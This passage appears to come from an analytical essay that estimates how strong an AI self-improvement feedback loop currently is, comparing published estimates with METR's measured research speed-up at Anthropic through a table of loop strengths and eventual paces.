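Naam estimates that the self-improvement loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That puts its current strength at roughly 0.1 to 0.2 on Cunningham and colleagues' scale, where a loop sustains itself at 1. Their own figure of 0.56 would need to rise only 1.8-fold.

Much of this gap disappears if the same formula uses a smaller uplift. A strength of 0.1 to 0.2 corresponds to total research effort growing about 1.3x to 1.6x over the 16 points, instead of 4x. A 4x uplift for people alone would give 1.6x if people have a weight of one third in research and computing is fixed. Cunningham and colleagues also say that a gain in human tasks raises research output by a smaller factor, because people are only one of its inputs, but they still use the full 4x in their calculation.

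Naam also has reasons to expect the contribution of AI to be small. OpenAI's models completed only 86% of research tasks on their own, even among tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. An autonomous AI researcher would have to complete long chains of such tasks. If each succeeded 86% of the time and nobody corrected the errors, a chain of ten would succeed about 22% of the time. This is a good argument against full automation in the near future, but a weaker one against large uplift, because researchers can check the work and fix what fails.

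Both estimates are therefore sensitive to the increase in total research effort per point of capability, which nobody has measured well. They differ in how far they place AI progress from the threshold, but neither shows that progress has passed it.

### What a doubled pace implies

A loop with a strength below one still makes progress faster. Suppose people and computing keep growing at steady rates. The progress this produces makes AI more useful for research, which adds a fraction s of that progress, where s is the strength of the loop. The extra progress adds another s², then s³, and so on, so the total is 1/(1 − s) times what people and computing would have produced without the loop. The pace eventually settles at this level, and growth is exponential again.

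The table applies this to the estimates above.

| Strength of the loop | Eventual pace compared with no loop | Increase in strength needed to reach one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (Naam, lower end) | 1.1x | 10x |
| 0.20 (Naam, upper end) | 1.25x | 5x |
| 0.29 | 1.4x | 3.5x |
| 0.47 | 1.9x | 2.1x |
| 0.56 (Cunningham and colleagues) | 2.3x | 1.8x |
| 0.90 | 10x | 1.1x |

A loop at about half the threshold strength would be enough to produce METR's 1.9x speed-up. A loop in Naam's range would eventually produce a speed-up of at most 1.25x, so METR's result is evidence that the loop at Anthropic is stronger than he thinks. Even the 1.4x figure, which includes all developers, is above that limit. If AI caused only 80% of the speed-up at Anthropic, its part would be about 1.7x, which still corresponds to a loop strength of 0.42.

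This comparison is rough because it assumes the pace has settled. When AI tools suddenly become useful, research effort jumps, and progress can for a while be faster than the loop can sustain. But the loop also takes time to have its full effect, so the first year may show only part of it. AI already gave some help in the earlier period, so the measured speed-up is smaller than the total effect.

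The finding should still change expectations. In August 2025 METR asked experts and experienced forecasters how likely it was that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029. Cunningham and colleagues report a median answer of 20% from the experts and 8% from the forecasters. METR's best estimate puts one leading company about halfway to that threefold pace a little over a year later, if the index fairly measures effective compute.

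But comparing the pace before and after October 2025 can't show whether the acceleration sustains itself, because every finite speed-up in the table corresponds to a loop strength below one, the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Anthropic has also kept adding people and computing power, which a self-sustaining acceleration wouldn't need.

A pace that kept rising would be stronger evidence, and the latest estimates suggest that it may be rising. Zvi cites at least 1.5x from the documentation for Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report. The Haiku 5.5 documentation gave 1.7x, and adding newer unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9x. If nothing else in the method changed, the newest models lie above the line through the earlier ones. But all three figures are within METR's 95% interval, so they are also compatible with a single change of pace.

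METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months. Infobae reports that METR has little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. According to Zvi, Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of these bottlenecks.
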